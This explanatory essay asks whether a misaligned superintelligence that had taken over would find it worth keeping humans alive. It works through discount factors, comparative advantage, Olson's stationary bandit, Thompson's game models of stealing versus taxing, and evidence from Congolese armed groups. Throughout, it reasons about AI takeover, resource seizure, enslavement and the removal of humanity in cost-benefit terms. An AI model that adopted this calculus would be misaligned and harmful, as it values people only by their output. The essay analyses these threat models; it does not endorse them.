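# Would It Pay an Advanced AI to Keep Humans Alive?

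## The investment question and the concepts it needs

Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Such a system might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. The fear is a takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against the will of humans. Humanity would then survive only if the AI left it alive. People often ask whether the AI would care about humans, but some economists and philosophers have looked at its incentives instead. The question is then whether an AI that cared only about its own goals, and could decide whether humans live, would gain more from what people produce than it would use up in keeping them alive.

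"Cared only about its own goals" is a strict condition. The economist Henry Thompson, in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), takes misalignment to mean that the AI gives human welfare a weight of zero, so it neither likes people nor hates them. A stock example, one of several in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It has no reason to feed people unless feeding them eventually leads to more paperclips.

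A small group of people who owned the most capable AI systems might face much the same choice as an AI, if those systems could do the work that the owners now buy from everyone else. A weight of zero is a harsher assumption about these owners than about an AI, since they are human and presumably care about some other people. Still, the calculation in both cases compares what other people add to the things the decision-maker wants with what they use up.

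"Value" in this sum means usefulness to somebody's goals, not moral worth. The price of a slave measured what a buyer expected to get out of a person, not what the person was worth morally. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might plan superbly and still not count human lives as good in themselves. Humans could still matter if the sum goes against them, and a result in their favour would not guarantee that anyone will treat them well.

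### Why an AI would want resources at all

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that we can't assume an AI with a modest aim would need only modest means and leave people alone with their farms and power stations. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and that one of these is a drive to acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published conference talk on the paper, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, and the goal of playing chess gives the robot no reason to mind whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of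 final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis may apply even to goals that look easy to satisfy. An AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as it had nothing better to do.

Philosophers have questioned whether an AI would pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they had plenty of uses for the money and were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about others, fairness and the rule of law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would seek power to a catastrophic degree and accept the resulting harm. This seems a good objection to the view that building a capable AI will almost certainly produce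 a dangerous one. It matters much less for the investment question, which is about what an AI without such scruples would do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much. Tarsney proves that nobody can rank all of an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about the agent's goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to avoid a few terrible ones, while an agent that is happy with almost none wants the power to bring about its few favourites, and these two kinds of power can favour different choices. The thesis predicts better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they would have to give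 up a great deal to get it. An AI that can decide whether humanity lives is, more or less by stipulation, in that position.

### Opportunity cost, present value and the discount factor

An AI that wants resources has to decide how to use them, and a standard economic tool for this is opportunity cost, the value of a resource's best alternative use. In an encyclopedia entry on the idea, the economist David R. Henderson gives the example of a student who pays $4,000 a year in tuition at a state college while the government adds a subsidy of $8,000. The year seems to cost $12,000, but the student could have earned $20,000 by working instead, so the true cost is $32,000, most of it lost wages. The opportunity cost of keeping humans alive might look similar to an AI. Food and medicine for everyone could take few resources, and the larger part could be the value of what the AI would otherwise do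 with the land and sunlight that people occupy.

Henderson excludes a student's room and board from the cost of college because the student would have to eat anyway. But an AI would have to count the upkeep of humans, meaning the resources needed to keep them alive and able to work, because it would spend resources on feeding humans only if there were humans.

Much of what humans could offer an AI would arrive later, and a later gain is worth less today. What a future gain is worth today is called its present value. Henderson calculates in a companion entry that, at an interest rate of 10 per cent, $100 a year from now has a present value of about $91, because $91 invested today would grow to roughly $100. The same $100 twenty years from now has a present value of only about $15. The interest rate is a kind of opportunity cost. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Appendix C — Present Discounted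 Value*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains that an investor picks a rate to match the return on other available investments, plus something for risk. An AI that could double its stock of factories every year would have a very good alternative investment, so it would value $100 of human output due next year at $50 or less.

Game theorists usually express the same thing with a discount factor, written δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit of gain received one period from now. An interest rate of 10 per cent corresponds to a δ of about 0.91, and a patient agent has a δ close to 1. Discounting by δ gives a finite value to a stream of gains that never ends. If an agent receives an amount c now and in every later period, the stream is worth c + δc + δ²c + …, which Slantchev (2004) shows in the lecture notes *Game Theory* is equal to c/(1 − δ). If z = 1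 + δ + δ² + …, then δz is the same series without its first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ).

Small differences in δ have large effects. If humans handed over one tonne of steel a year forever, an AI with a δ of 0.9 would value the stream at 10 tonnes today, and an AI with a δ of 0.99 would value it at 100. Game Theory 101's *Discount Factors*, a page from an online course, attributes discounting to the time value of money, impatience, and the chance that the game ends before the next period. So an AI with no impatience might still discount the future steeply if it expected a rival to destroy it soon.

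### Comparative advantage

A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly every task, but according to an old argument in economics, it could still have a use for their work. A producer has an absolute advantage in a good if it can make the good with less effort than others can, and a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other things to make it than others would. Trade depends on comparative advantage, a result that Boudreaux's *Comparative Advantage* credits to David Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* of 1817. When the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name an idea in economics that was both universally true and not obvious, Samuelson chose comparative advantage.

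The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, which each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

| Hours of labour | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

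Freedonia makes both goods faster, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But the gains from trade depend on how much of one good each country gives up to make the other. In the six hours Freedonia spends making 10 hotdogs, it could bake 22.5 buns, so it gives up 2.25 buns per hotdog. Sylvania can make either 10 hotdogs or 15 buns in ten hours, so it gives up only 1.5 buns per hotdog. Sylvania therefore has the comparative advantage in hotdogs, even though it makes them more slowly.

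Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Freedonia bakes 60 buns in 16 hours and makes 15 hotdogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Then they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. Both countries eat what they would have eaten without trade, but Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania has saved five. They trade at two buns per hotdog, but as Boudreaux explains for a similar case, any price between the number of buns Sylvania gives up to make a hotdog and the number Freedonia gives up leaves both better off.

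The hope is that humanity could be like Sylvania, slower than the AI at everything but still worth buying from because the AI has better uses for its own time. But Yudkowsky offers the example as a warning, because the saving from trade is calculated on the assumption that Sylvania's workers will continue to exist, without counting the cost of keeping them alive.

### The decision rule

The pieces now fit into one comparison. An AI that cared only about its own goals would keep humans if the present value of what they yield, minus their upkeep and the risk they pose, exceeded the present value of what the same resources would yield in their best other use. In symbols, with PV for present value:

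PV(Y − U − R) > PV(A)

Y is everything people supply that serves the AI's goals, including labour, goods and knowledge. U is their upkeep. R is the expected loss in each period from human revolt or sabotage, calculated as the chance of a damaging act multiplied by the damage. A is the yield, after machine upkeep, of the replacement option, in which the AI removes humans and puts machines on the resources they used. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be potential threats and certainly are physical resources. The threat raises R, and the resources, along with the land and energy that people use, raise A.

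Nothing should be counted in both U and A. For example, if U already includes the grain that people eat, valued at what the AI could otherwise have made from it, then A must not include that grain.

Suppose humans yield 10 units a year, their upkeep uses 3, and the risk they pose subtracts 1, leaving a surplus of 6. If machines on the same land and energy would yield 8, the AI does better without the humans, even though they produce a surplus. If the machines would yield only 5, because the AI had few other uses for the land or because machines were bad at the work, the same humans would be a good investment. An argument that people would survive under an AI therefore has to cover A, the yield from the alternative use, as well as people's productivity.

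Patience does not change the ranking in this example, because both streams are level and are therefore divided by the same 1 − δ. An AI with a δ of 0.9 compares 60 with 80, and an AI with a δ of 0.99 compares 600 with 800. Patience matters when costs and gains fall at different times, as they would in reality. A child takes many years to become a productive adult, machines take time and materials to build, and seizing everything at once brings a one-time windfall.

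The answer also holds only while the figures stay the same. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because cooperation gets it the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would turn on people at once. A favourable result in the first year after a takeover might therefore not hold in the fiftieth, by which time the AI might have better machines.

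### Four outcomes

"Keeping humans alive" covers three very different alternatives to extinction. In the best, a flourishing civilisation continues, in which people govern themselves, keep most of what they make and set their own aims, with a powerful AI as neighbour or trading partner. In the second, humanity survives in large numbers as a taxed or ruled population. People work and raise families, but the AI takes a share of what they produce and sets the limits, which is roughly what Thompson expects of a patient AI. In the third, the AI keeps a small captive population, perhaps a few thousand people, for some purpose it could not achieve with fewer resources by other means. The species would then survive, but it would include almost none of the people now alive or the descendants they might have had.

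An AI guided by the decision rule would compare all four outcomes, and every population size in between, and choose whichever left it with the most. The value of one more person matters more to that choice than the average value of a person. Suppose that ten thousand people could supply nearly everything an AI wanted from humanity, such as a record of how human bodies and minds work. The next billion would add almost nothing to Y, but each of them would still need food and take up land that machines could use. The rule would therefore favour keeping only ten thousand people alive.

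## The case that a powerful AI would tax humanity rather than destroy it

Thompson expects a patient AI to keep a large human population alive and to live partly off what those people produce. Thompson's paper, released in November 2025 and revised in June 2026, considers a misaligned AI that wants resources and, in most versions of the model, is stronger than any human government. Thompson argues that even this AI would usually stop short of taking everything, because people who lose everything stop producing. Economists originally developed this reasoning to explain why armed men who could plunder a village often tax it instead, and the best-known version is Mancur Olson's.

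### Olson's bandits

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, took the idea from 1920s China, where warlords ruled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed people heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits and defeated the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This is puzzling at first, because roving bandits rob people and leave, while Feng robbed them year after year.

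Olson answers that roving bandits have almost no reason to hold back, since anything they leave behind will go to the next gang. People who expect such raids produce little, and soon there is little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory and keeps other thieves out, so he benefits if the next harvest is good. He therefore takes only a share and lets people keep the rest. He also forbids others to murder or maim them, because deaths and injuries would reduce the output he can tax.

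The share the ruler takes depends on how people respond to taxes. Suppose they would produce 100 units of grain with no tax, and their output falls to 100(1 − t) at a tax rate of t. He collects a fraction t of that, or 100t(1 − t).

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
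| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The derivative of revenue with respect to the tax rate t is 100(1 − 2t), which reaches zero at t = 50%, so a ruler who cares only about revenue sets the tax at 50%. People keep 25 units instead of the 100 they would have with no tax. The ruler collects 25 of the 75 units they lose, and nobody grows the other 50. If output fell more sharply as taxes rose, the best rate for the ruler would be lower.

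The ruler's share also determines how much he will spend on his subjects. Olson calls the ruler's stake in total output an encompassing interest. A ruler who takes half of all output also gets half of any increase, so he would spend 10 units of grain on a canal that raised the harvest by more than 20. He would not build one that raised it by 15, even though the country would be richer for it, because he would get only 7.5. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) extends the theory and proves that a democratic majority whose members earn incomes in the market takes less from society than an autocrat does. When taxes reduce output, the majority loses wages as well as revenue, while the autocrat loses only revenue. An AI that lived on human taxes would be in the autocrat's position.

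Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison fits the AI case well but isn't entirely comforting, because a rancher also decides how many cattle to keep and whether the land would earn more without them.

Olson points out limits to his theory. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield that year. If he has no reason to care about the future, he behaves like a roving bandit. Olson also remarks that hunter-gatherer tribes had little or no reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough above subsistence to justify guarding them. So even among humans, the strong have an encompassing interest in the weak only where the weak produce a surplus worth collecting.

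Some economists doubt that real dictators behave this way even when they are secure. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Thompson's AI may fit the theory better than Stalin and Mao did, because it wants human output only as a means to its goal and has no interest in terror or ideology for their own sake. But it would also stop taxing humans as soon as something else served that goal better.

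### Thompson's four games

Thompson's running example is an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips, in a world where humans own the zinc. The paper analyzes four games between the AI and humanity, and humanity's position is weaker in each game than in the one before.

In the first, humans still have a government that can punish the AI. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and it gains more by stealing if nobody responds. Humans can respond by taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as a fine, a cap on the AI's electricity and computing power, or the loss of its internet access. The penalty is harsh enough that the AI would rather have bought the zinc. Thompson predicts the AI's choice by first working out how humans would respond to a theft. If they would lose 5 by accepting it and 3 by punishing it, they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this will buy. If they would lose 8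 by punishing it, they will accept the theft, and the AI will steal. An AI that expects punishment would obey the law even if it didn't care about the law. Thompson expects some theft even with good enforcement, as there is some crime now, because stopping all of it would cost too much.

In the second game, no government can punish the AI, but several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move part of their zinc production from one area to another. If the local AI steals everything, people leave for good and its later takings fall. It can instead skim, taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this competition a "market for theft". It limits how much the AI takes, but it never leads the AI to buy its zinc, because skimming always brings in more than buying.

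The threat to leave works only if some rival would take less. Thompson suggests that a rival might do so because it needs little zinc, because it is kinder to people, or because stealing is where its comparative advantage lies. Low demand seems to me too unreliable to count on, because a rival that needs little zinc also has little reason to make room for people who produce it.

In the third game people have nowhere to go, perhaps because the AIs collude or because one of them is far stronger than the rest. This is Olson's stationary bandit on a global scale, and taxing takes the place of skimming. Three payoffs matter:

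- S is what the AI gets in the first period if it steals everything.
- T is what it gets in every period if it taxes and leaves people enough to make further production worthwhile.
- s is what theft brings in each later period, once people have lost their reason to produce much.

S is larger than T, and T is larger than s. With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) today. Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later period, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

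T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of stealing. The left-hand side is the discounted fall in its later takings if it steals. If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the condition simplifies to 9δ ≥ 6, so the AI taxes if δ is at least about 0.67. With δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 40 to the AI and stealing is worth 19. With δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and stealing is worth 11, so it steals.

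The threshold depends a good deal on the payoffs. If the tax brought in only 2 per period, δ would have to be at least 0.89. If people kept producing under constant theft, so that s was 3, δ would have to be at least 0.86, which means people are better protected when robbing them would ruin their output.

Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient enough, because it could keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. But even a long-lived AI would have a δ of at most 0.5 if its factories doubled every year, so with the payoffs above it would steal everything and invest the proceeds. Thompson also warns that some proposals for safer AI could backfire. Several researchers have suggested building AI systems that care only about the short term, which they think would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. If one became dominant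 anyway, it would have the roving bandit's incentives.

Thompson argues that a patient AI might even limit its own power by committing to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, because people produce more when they trust such limits. Olson was more doubtful about such promises, since an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge who tries to enforce them, and his subjects know it. That problem would be worse with an AI that nobody could resist.

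### Trading with a stronger party on credit

In the fourth game, the AI has no long-term stake. It has one opportunity to take what humans have, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc and none can count on being there next time. Thompson borrows the solution from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of commerce in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century.

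Caravans, typically of about 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the Angolan coast to obtain ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. They controlled the supply of guns and could escape to the coast after a raid, while the villagers who gathered the goods could not easily flee or pursue them. Yet caravans and villagers traded on a large scale. Leeson argues that villagers kept little in store and sold on credit. Caravans paid in advance with cloth, alcohol or tobacco, and the villagers then collected the rubber or hunted the elephants. A caravan could not steal rubber that was still in the forest, and it could not easily take back its payment because the villagers soon drank, smoked or otherwise used it up.

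In Thompson's version, humans move first and choose how much zinc to produce. If they build up a large stock, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay in advance for future zinc. Paying in advance brings the AI a gain of E after a delay, while ignoring humans brings it I immediately from its other business. With β as the discount factor for the delay, the AI pays if βE ≥ I, or β ≥ I/E. The AI therefore has to be more patient when its other opportunities are better. If E is 4 and I is 3, β has to be at least 0.75. If I is 3.9, β has to be at least 0.975.

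Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, so it is not a systematic record. References to villagers selling on credit are rare in the first half of the century, when caravans came largely for slaves, and common in the second half, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. Credit worked poorly when the stronger party wanted people, because villagers could leave rubber in the trees but could not put themselves out of reach in the same way.

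It also gave caravans a stake in the villagers' safety, because a villager who owed rubber had to be alive and well to deliver it. Debtors became, in Leeson's phrase, "productive assets". Still, Leeson notes that a caravan with a monopoly could in principle have paid villagers barely more than they would have had without trade. Some villagers did much better, which Leeson takes as a sign that caravans were competing for their goods. A single dominant AI would face no such competition.

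### The three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither impose credible sanctions nor leave, and the AI is impatient. If any of these conditions fails, the AI does better by taking less than everything. Thompson therefore thinks misalignment and overwhelming power are not enough to cause a catastrophe.

The argument extends to slavery. An AI that owned people and paid them nothing would still want them to be productive, so Thompson expects a patient one to provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised the total it could extract over time. It would avoid torture that reduced output. This gives people some protection against pointless cruelty, but slave-owners have often used a great deal of cruelty to increase output.

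Marginal Revolution's short post on the paper, *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, welcomed it as a contribution to a formal literature on AI doom but added that no single paper should count as the final word. The model can be partly tested because armed groups still face Thompson's choice between taxing and plundering.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra collected evidence on when bandits settle down. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2018), published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, draws on the histories since 1995 of 239 villages and 411 nearby mining sites in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas. To reconstruct these histories, surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewed households in private, and checked the answers against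 an account that local history specialists had put together.

The study uses two sudden changes in mineral prices. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 per kilogram, before the price collapsed at the end of the year. Gold rose sharply later in the decade. Armed groups can tax coltan more easily than gold. A miner might produce 20 kilograms of coltan in a day, and porters carry it out in sacks along roads that armed groups can block. A day's gold weighs a few grams, and miners hide it. If armed groups settle where there is something to tax, they should go to the mines when coltan prices are high and to the villages where miners spend their money when gold prices are high.

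Sánchez de la Sierra combined several signs of settled rule at a mine, including regular taxes, a monopoly of violence and protection, into one index. A doubling of the world coltan price raised the index by 0.16 standard deviations, a standard deviation being the usual measure of variation across places and years. A doubling of the gold price raised a similar index for villages by 0.33. The effect of coltan was concentrated near airstrips, from which traders could fly the ore out. Some groups came to closely resemble governments. One of them controlled 108 villages, taxed 38,480 adults, held censuses, ran courts and had its own anthem. It also charged businesses a 10 per cent turnover tax, and its setting of that rate to compete with the state's is a small real example of Thompson's market for theft.

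But the Congolese armed groups also competed by attacking the places where people lived and worked. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas, as the groups fought over places that had become worth holding. Thompson's rival AIs compete by taking less from people, but they might also fight over humans who are valuable to them.

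The results on welfare are mixed too. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and migration into a village. Compared with having no stationary bandit, rule by a militia raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations, and rule by Congolese army units, which ran illegal protection rackets, raised it by 0.32. Rule by outside groups with few ties to the population brought no clear gain, although these groups also collected taxes and often provided security. A misaligned AI gives human welfare no weight, so the outside groups are probably the closest comparison. Their results suggest that a ruler interested only in extraction may keep people alive and working without leaving them any better off than they were in a dangerous place without a ruler.

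None of this isolates the effect of patience, since a higher coltan price makes a mine worth keeping but also attracts rivals who may soon take it. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating it. In 2009 a Congolese army operation drove a rebel group, the FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing. The rebels survived in the surrounding forest and the army was too weak to protect the villages, so the rebels could still raid them but could no longer count on next year's taxes.

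The rebels returned to the same villages as plunderers. Henn and colleagues estimate that the operation raised the yearly rates of kidnapping, plunder and rape in the targeted villages by 24, 10 and 18 percentage points, and the rise in attacks lasted four to five years. The rebels avoided villages where soldiers were staying and used informants to find out where the wealth was, so theft explains their behaviour better than revenge or an attempt to win back territory. A villager said in an interview that armed men who do not hold a village for long have "nothing for them to save" there. This strongly supports the link between a long horizon and restraint, and shows how quickly restraint can disappear.

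The evidence is weaker on whether an AI would need people at all, because the rebels did not have the option of using machines instead. Artisanal miners dug the coltan and gold by hand with very little equipment, so an armed group that killed or drove them all away would have had no income.

### What the model leaves out

None of Thompson's four games gives the AI that choice either. Depending on the game, it can buy, steal, skim, tax or ignore, but it cannot remove humans and mine the zinc itself. Even when it steals in every period of the third game, people stay alive and keep producing s for it to take. The condition δ(S − s) ≥ S − T therefore compares two ways of living off humans. In terms of the decision rule, T is roughly what people yield after the AI has left them their upkeep. The condition omits A, the yield from replacing them. Once A is included, patience may work against humans,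 because a patient AI would be more willing to use resources up front to build their replacements.

In a footnote, Thompson appeals to comparative advantage to explain why an AI would value human output. The AI would save its processing power for work such as interstellar engineering or nanomachine design and leave zinc production to humans, whose output it would tax.

The whole third game depends on this argument, which is persuasive if every hour of mining takes an hour of a superintelligence's attention. But digging up ore does not need a superintelligence, and an AI that could design nanomachines could presumably design a mining machine with a small, cheap controller. The AI would then compare a human miner with that machine. Both need energy and materials, but the human also needs farmland, housing and about two decades to grow up. Humans might still win for a while, especially if machines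 were scarce and people were already there, but that depends on the actual costs, which cannot be worked out from comparative advantage.

Another problem with the fourth game is that it assumes humans can refuse to produce and the AI cannot make them. An AI that no army could resist would presumably have ways to compel work, and Thompson's own discussion of slavery assumes that it does. If the AI can force people to produce, their threat to stop is much weaker. Leeson's caravans combined trade with forced labor, buying rubber from villagers on credit and often using large numbers of slaves to carry their goods.

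Withholding output also protects only things that do not exist until people produce them. The promised rubber was of no use to a caravan until somebody had collected it, and the caravans did not want the forest. Zinc is a strange example because the ore is in the ground whether or not anyone mines it. If the AI wanted the deposit, or the land and sunlight around it, people could not withhold these by going on strike, and producing less would only reduce what the AI would lose by removing them.

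Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that humanity could pay such an AI to do less damage, and would have more reason to find the money if the damage were greater. But humans would also have to own something that the AI lacked and could not simply take, and Thompson describes this AI as possibly self-sufficient. Payment might still work if the damage were easy to avoid, because even a small favour could be worth more to the AI than the trouble of filtering its smoke. It would be much harder to pay an AI enough to leave people the land they live on.

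## The case for investing in human productivity over the long run

Thompson's AI takes a share of whatever people produce. An AI that planned further ahead might do better by raising the amount they can produce, as a landlord might drain a field before renting it out. The argument starts from the claim that intelligence is the source of productive capacity. Land, ore and sunlight existed ten thousand years ago, and people get far more out of them today mainly because they worked out how. Billions of minds that can do such work already exist, so an AI that wanted more output should treat them as capital, something that yields output for many years and that its owner can build up or run down.

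### Where the argument comes from

The economist Julian Simon gave an early version of this argument in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), where he disputed the fear that humanity was running out of natural resources. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to look for more of it, use less, recycle it and find substitutes. Simon concluded that the ultimate resource is the human capacity to invent and adapt. If he was right, an AI short of zinc should look after whatever might find more zinc or a substitute for it. That could include people, but Simon's reasoning doesn't show that it must, because he was comparing a world with more people to one with fewer, and people were the only inventors in both.

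Growth economists have made the link between minds and output more exact. They start from Paul Romer's observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. The economist Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the code only once. New ideas come from researchers, and Jones describes how fast they come with one equation:

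Ȧ/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people.
- Ȧ ("A dot") is the rate at which that stock is increasing, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate.
- R is the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce new ideas twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them discover the same things.
- β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows. It has nothing to do with the discount factor β in Thompson's fourth game.

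For the American economy as a whole, Jones puts β at about 3 if λ is 1. Each doubling of A then requires 2³ = 8 times as many researchers to keep ideas growing at the same rate. For computer chips, β is only about 0.2, so each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip requires about 15 per cent more research than the last. But these increases compound. The number of transistors doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, and by the end a doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s.

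Since ideas keep getting harder to find, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. Jones finds that, in the long run, income per person grows about a third as fast as the population. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, income per person would grow by about 0.3 per cent. If the number of researchers shrank steadily, the stock of ideas would level off and living standards would stop rising. So an AI that had to rely on human researchers would want the human population to grow.

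It could also train many more of them. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, or one or two in every thousand. Tripling their number would eventually raise income per person by about 44 per cent, and multiplying their number by seven would raise income by about 91 per cent. Many of the people who could become researchers are in poor countries, and many are women, who made up less than 12 per cent of American inventors in 2016.

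Because ideas are nonrival, the same idea is worth more in a bigger economy, an advantage that Thompson's zinc lacks. Suppose an AI's machines produce a million units a year and humanity's upkeep takes 10 of them. If human ideas made the machines 0.001 per cent more productive, the extra 10 units would cover the upkeep, and the ideas would keep raising output in later years. As the AI's output grew, a smaller percentage improvement would cover the same upkeep.

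### What an AI could invest in, and what it might get back

Many of the investments would be ones a sensible government makes. An AI could cure diseases that keep people from working, teach more people and do it better, and give them better tools, including weaker AI systems. It might also try to make people smarter with drugs, implants or genetic changes. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to an AI that its writers suspect of running our world as a simulation, appeals only to the AI's interest in paperclips when it asks the AI to upgrade human cognition as far as it thinks safe.

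One promised return on investing in humans is ideas that the AI would not have had. Chance events in training could leave the AI with blind spots that it cannot detect itself. AlphaZero, for example, played Go far better than any human but blundered when researchers added one or two meaningless stones to the board. One of the writers making this case had a stroke and felt that his thinking was intact, but still asked relatives to watch for lapses. A superintelligence might also want others to watch for lapses in its thinking.

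In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that a superintelligence in need of varied advice could design many AI minds that differ from each other far more than people do and use much less energy. They point out that a human and an AI playing chess together now play worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use an AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI would by itself. This seems mostly right, although an AI that designed its own advisers might pass its blind spots on to them, and humans are a kind of mind it did not make. Even so, a few thousand people would probably be enough to check for those blind spots.

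People might also be valuable as a source of information about people. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that much of what an AI would need to learn about the economy exists only once millions of people act on their preferences, so even an excellent simulator in a data centre could not produce it. Tests are a poor substitute. For example, on SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. Reed is explaining why companies will have to release AI systems into the economy to make them broadly capable, and an AI at that stage would plainly gain from having people around. After a takeover, the information would be much less useful. An AI that sells things to people or needs their cooperation has to know what they like, but it would have no such need if they were gone.

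*AI Needs Us?*, an online essay, makes a more general argument for keeping people alive as a source of data. It assumes that a superintelligence would want to learn as much as possible. Some systems are so complicated that the only way to find out what they will do is to let them run, and human society is probably one of them. Even predicting the 56th collision on a snooker table would require accounting for every particle in the universe. A commenter replied that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so the same argument would equally justify turning people into computers. That reply seems decisive, because being hard to predict does not make something worth predicting. An AI with a more practical interest in people, perhaps because it expected to meet alien civilisations like ours, might stop needing humans once it had enough data to simulate them well.

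Humanity could also serve as insurance for an AI, because people would eventually build advanced AI again if all the machines failed. The novelist Vernor Vinge called humanity a backup system, according to an interviewer who replied to *Wanted*, an online request for arguments that AI will need humans. But the new AI would probably have different goals, so a paperclip maximiser would gain few paperclips by keeping humans as a backup. It could protect itself better by storing copies of itself in several places. Vinge also said that it is very hard to remove every dependency on life. This is a better reason for caution in the first years, when an AI might not know which of its supply chains would fail without people.

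Finally, humans might prove useful in ways nobody has thought of yet. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* that an AI about to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal, and might learn that humans are useful. Killing everyone would be hard to reverse, so sparing them has option value, the value of keeping a choice open. An AI might also not fully understand its own goals, which would be another reason to wait.

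Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humans will turn out to be worth 10,000 units to the AI. The option of benefiting from them later is then worth 10 units, so the AI should keep them alive if that takes 8. If further study cut the chance to 1 in 10,000, the option would be worth 1 unit and the AI should give it up. A commenter on the letter, writing as the AI, made much the same point. It would probably keep humans in some form while it was unsure, but it would eventually settle on a strategy, and its uncertainty would then no longer protect them. The AI may also be able to preserve the option with fewer resources. Miller and colleagues ask an AI determined to kill people to make sure first that it can bring them back, and an AI with good enough records of human bodies and minds might think it could.

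### The comparison with bees

Optimists sometimes compare humanity's position with that of bees. Bees can be a nuisance, and people could probably wipe them out. But once people understood pollination, they had a selfish reason to protect bees. Anyone who had predicted ten thousand years ago that humans would exterminate bees as they grew more powerful would have been wrong. A superintelligence might likewise discover that people do something useful that is hard to replace, and decide to look after them.

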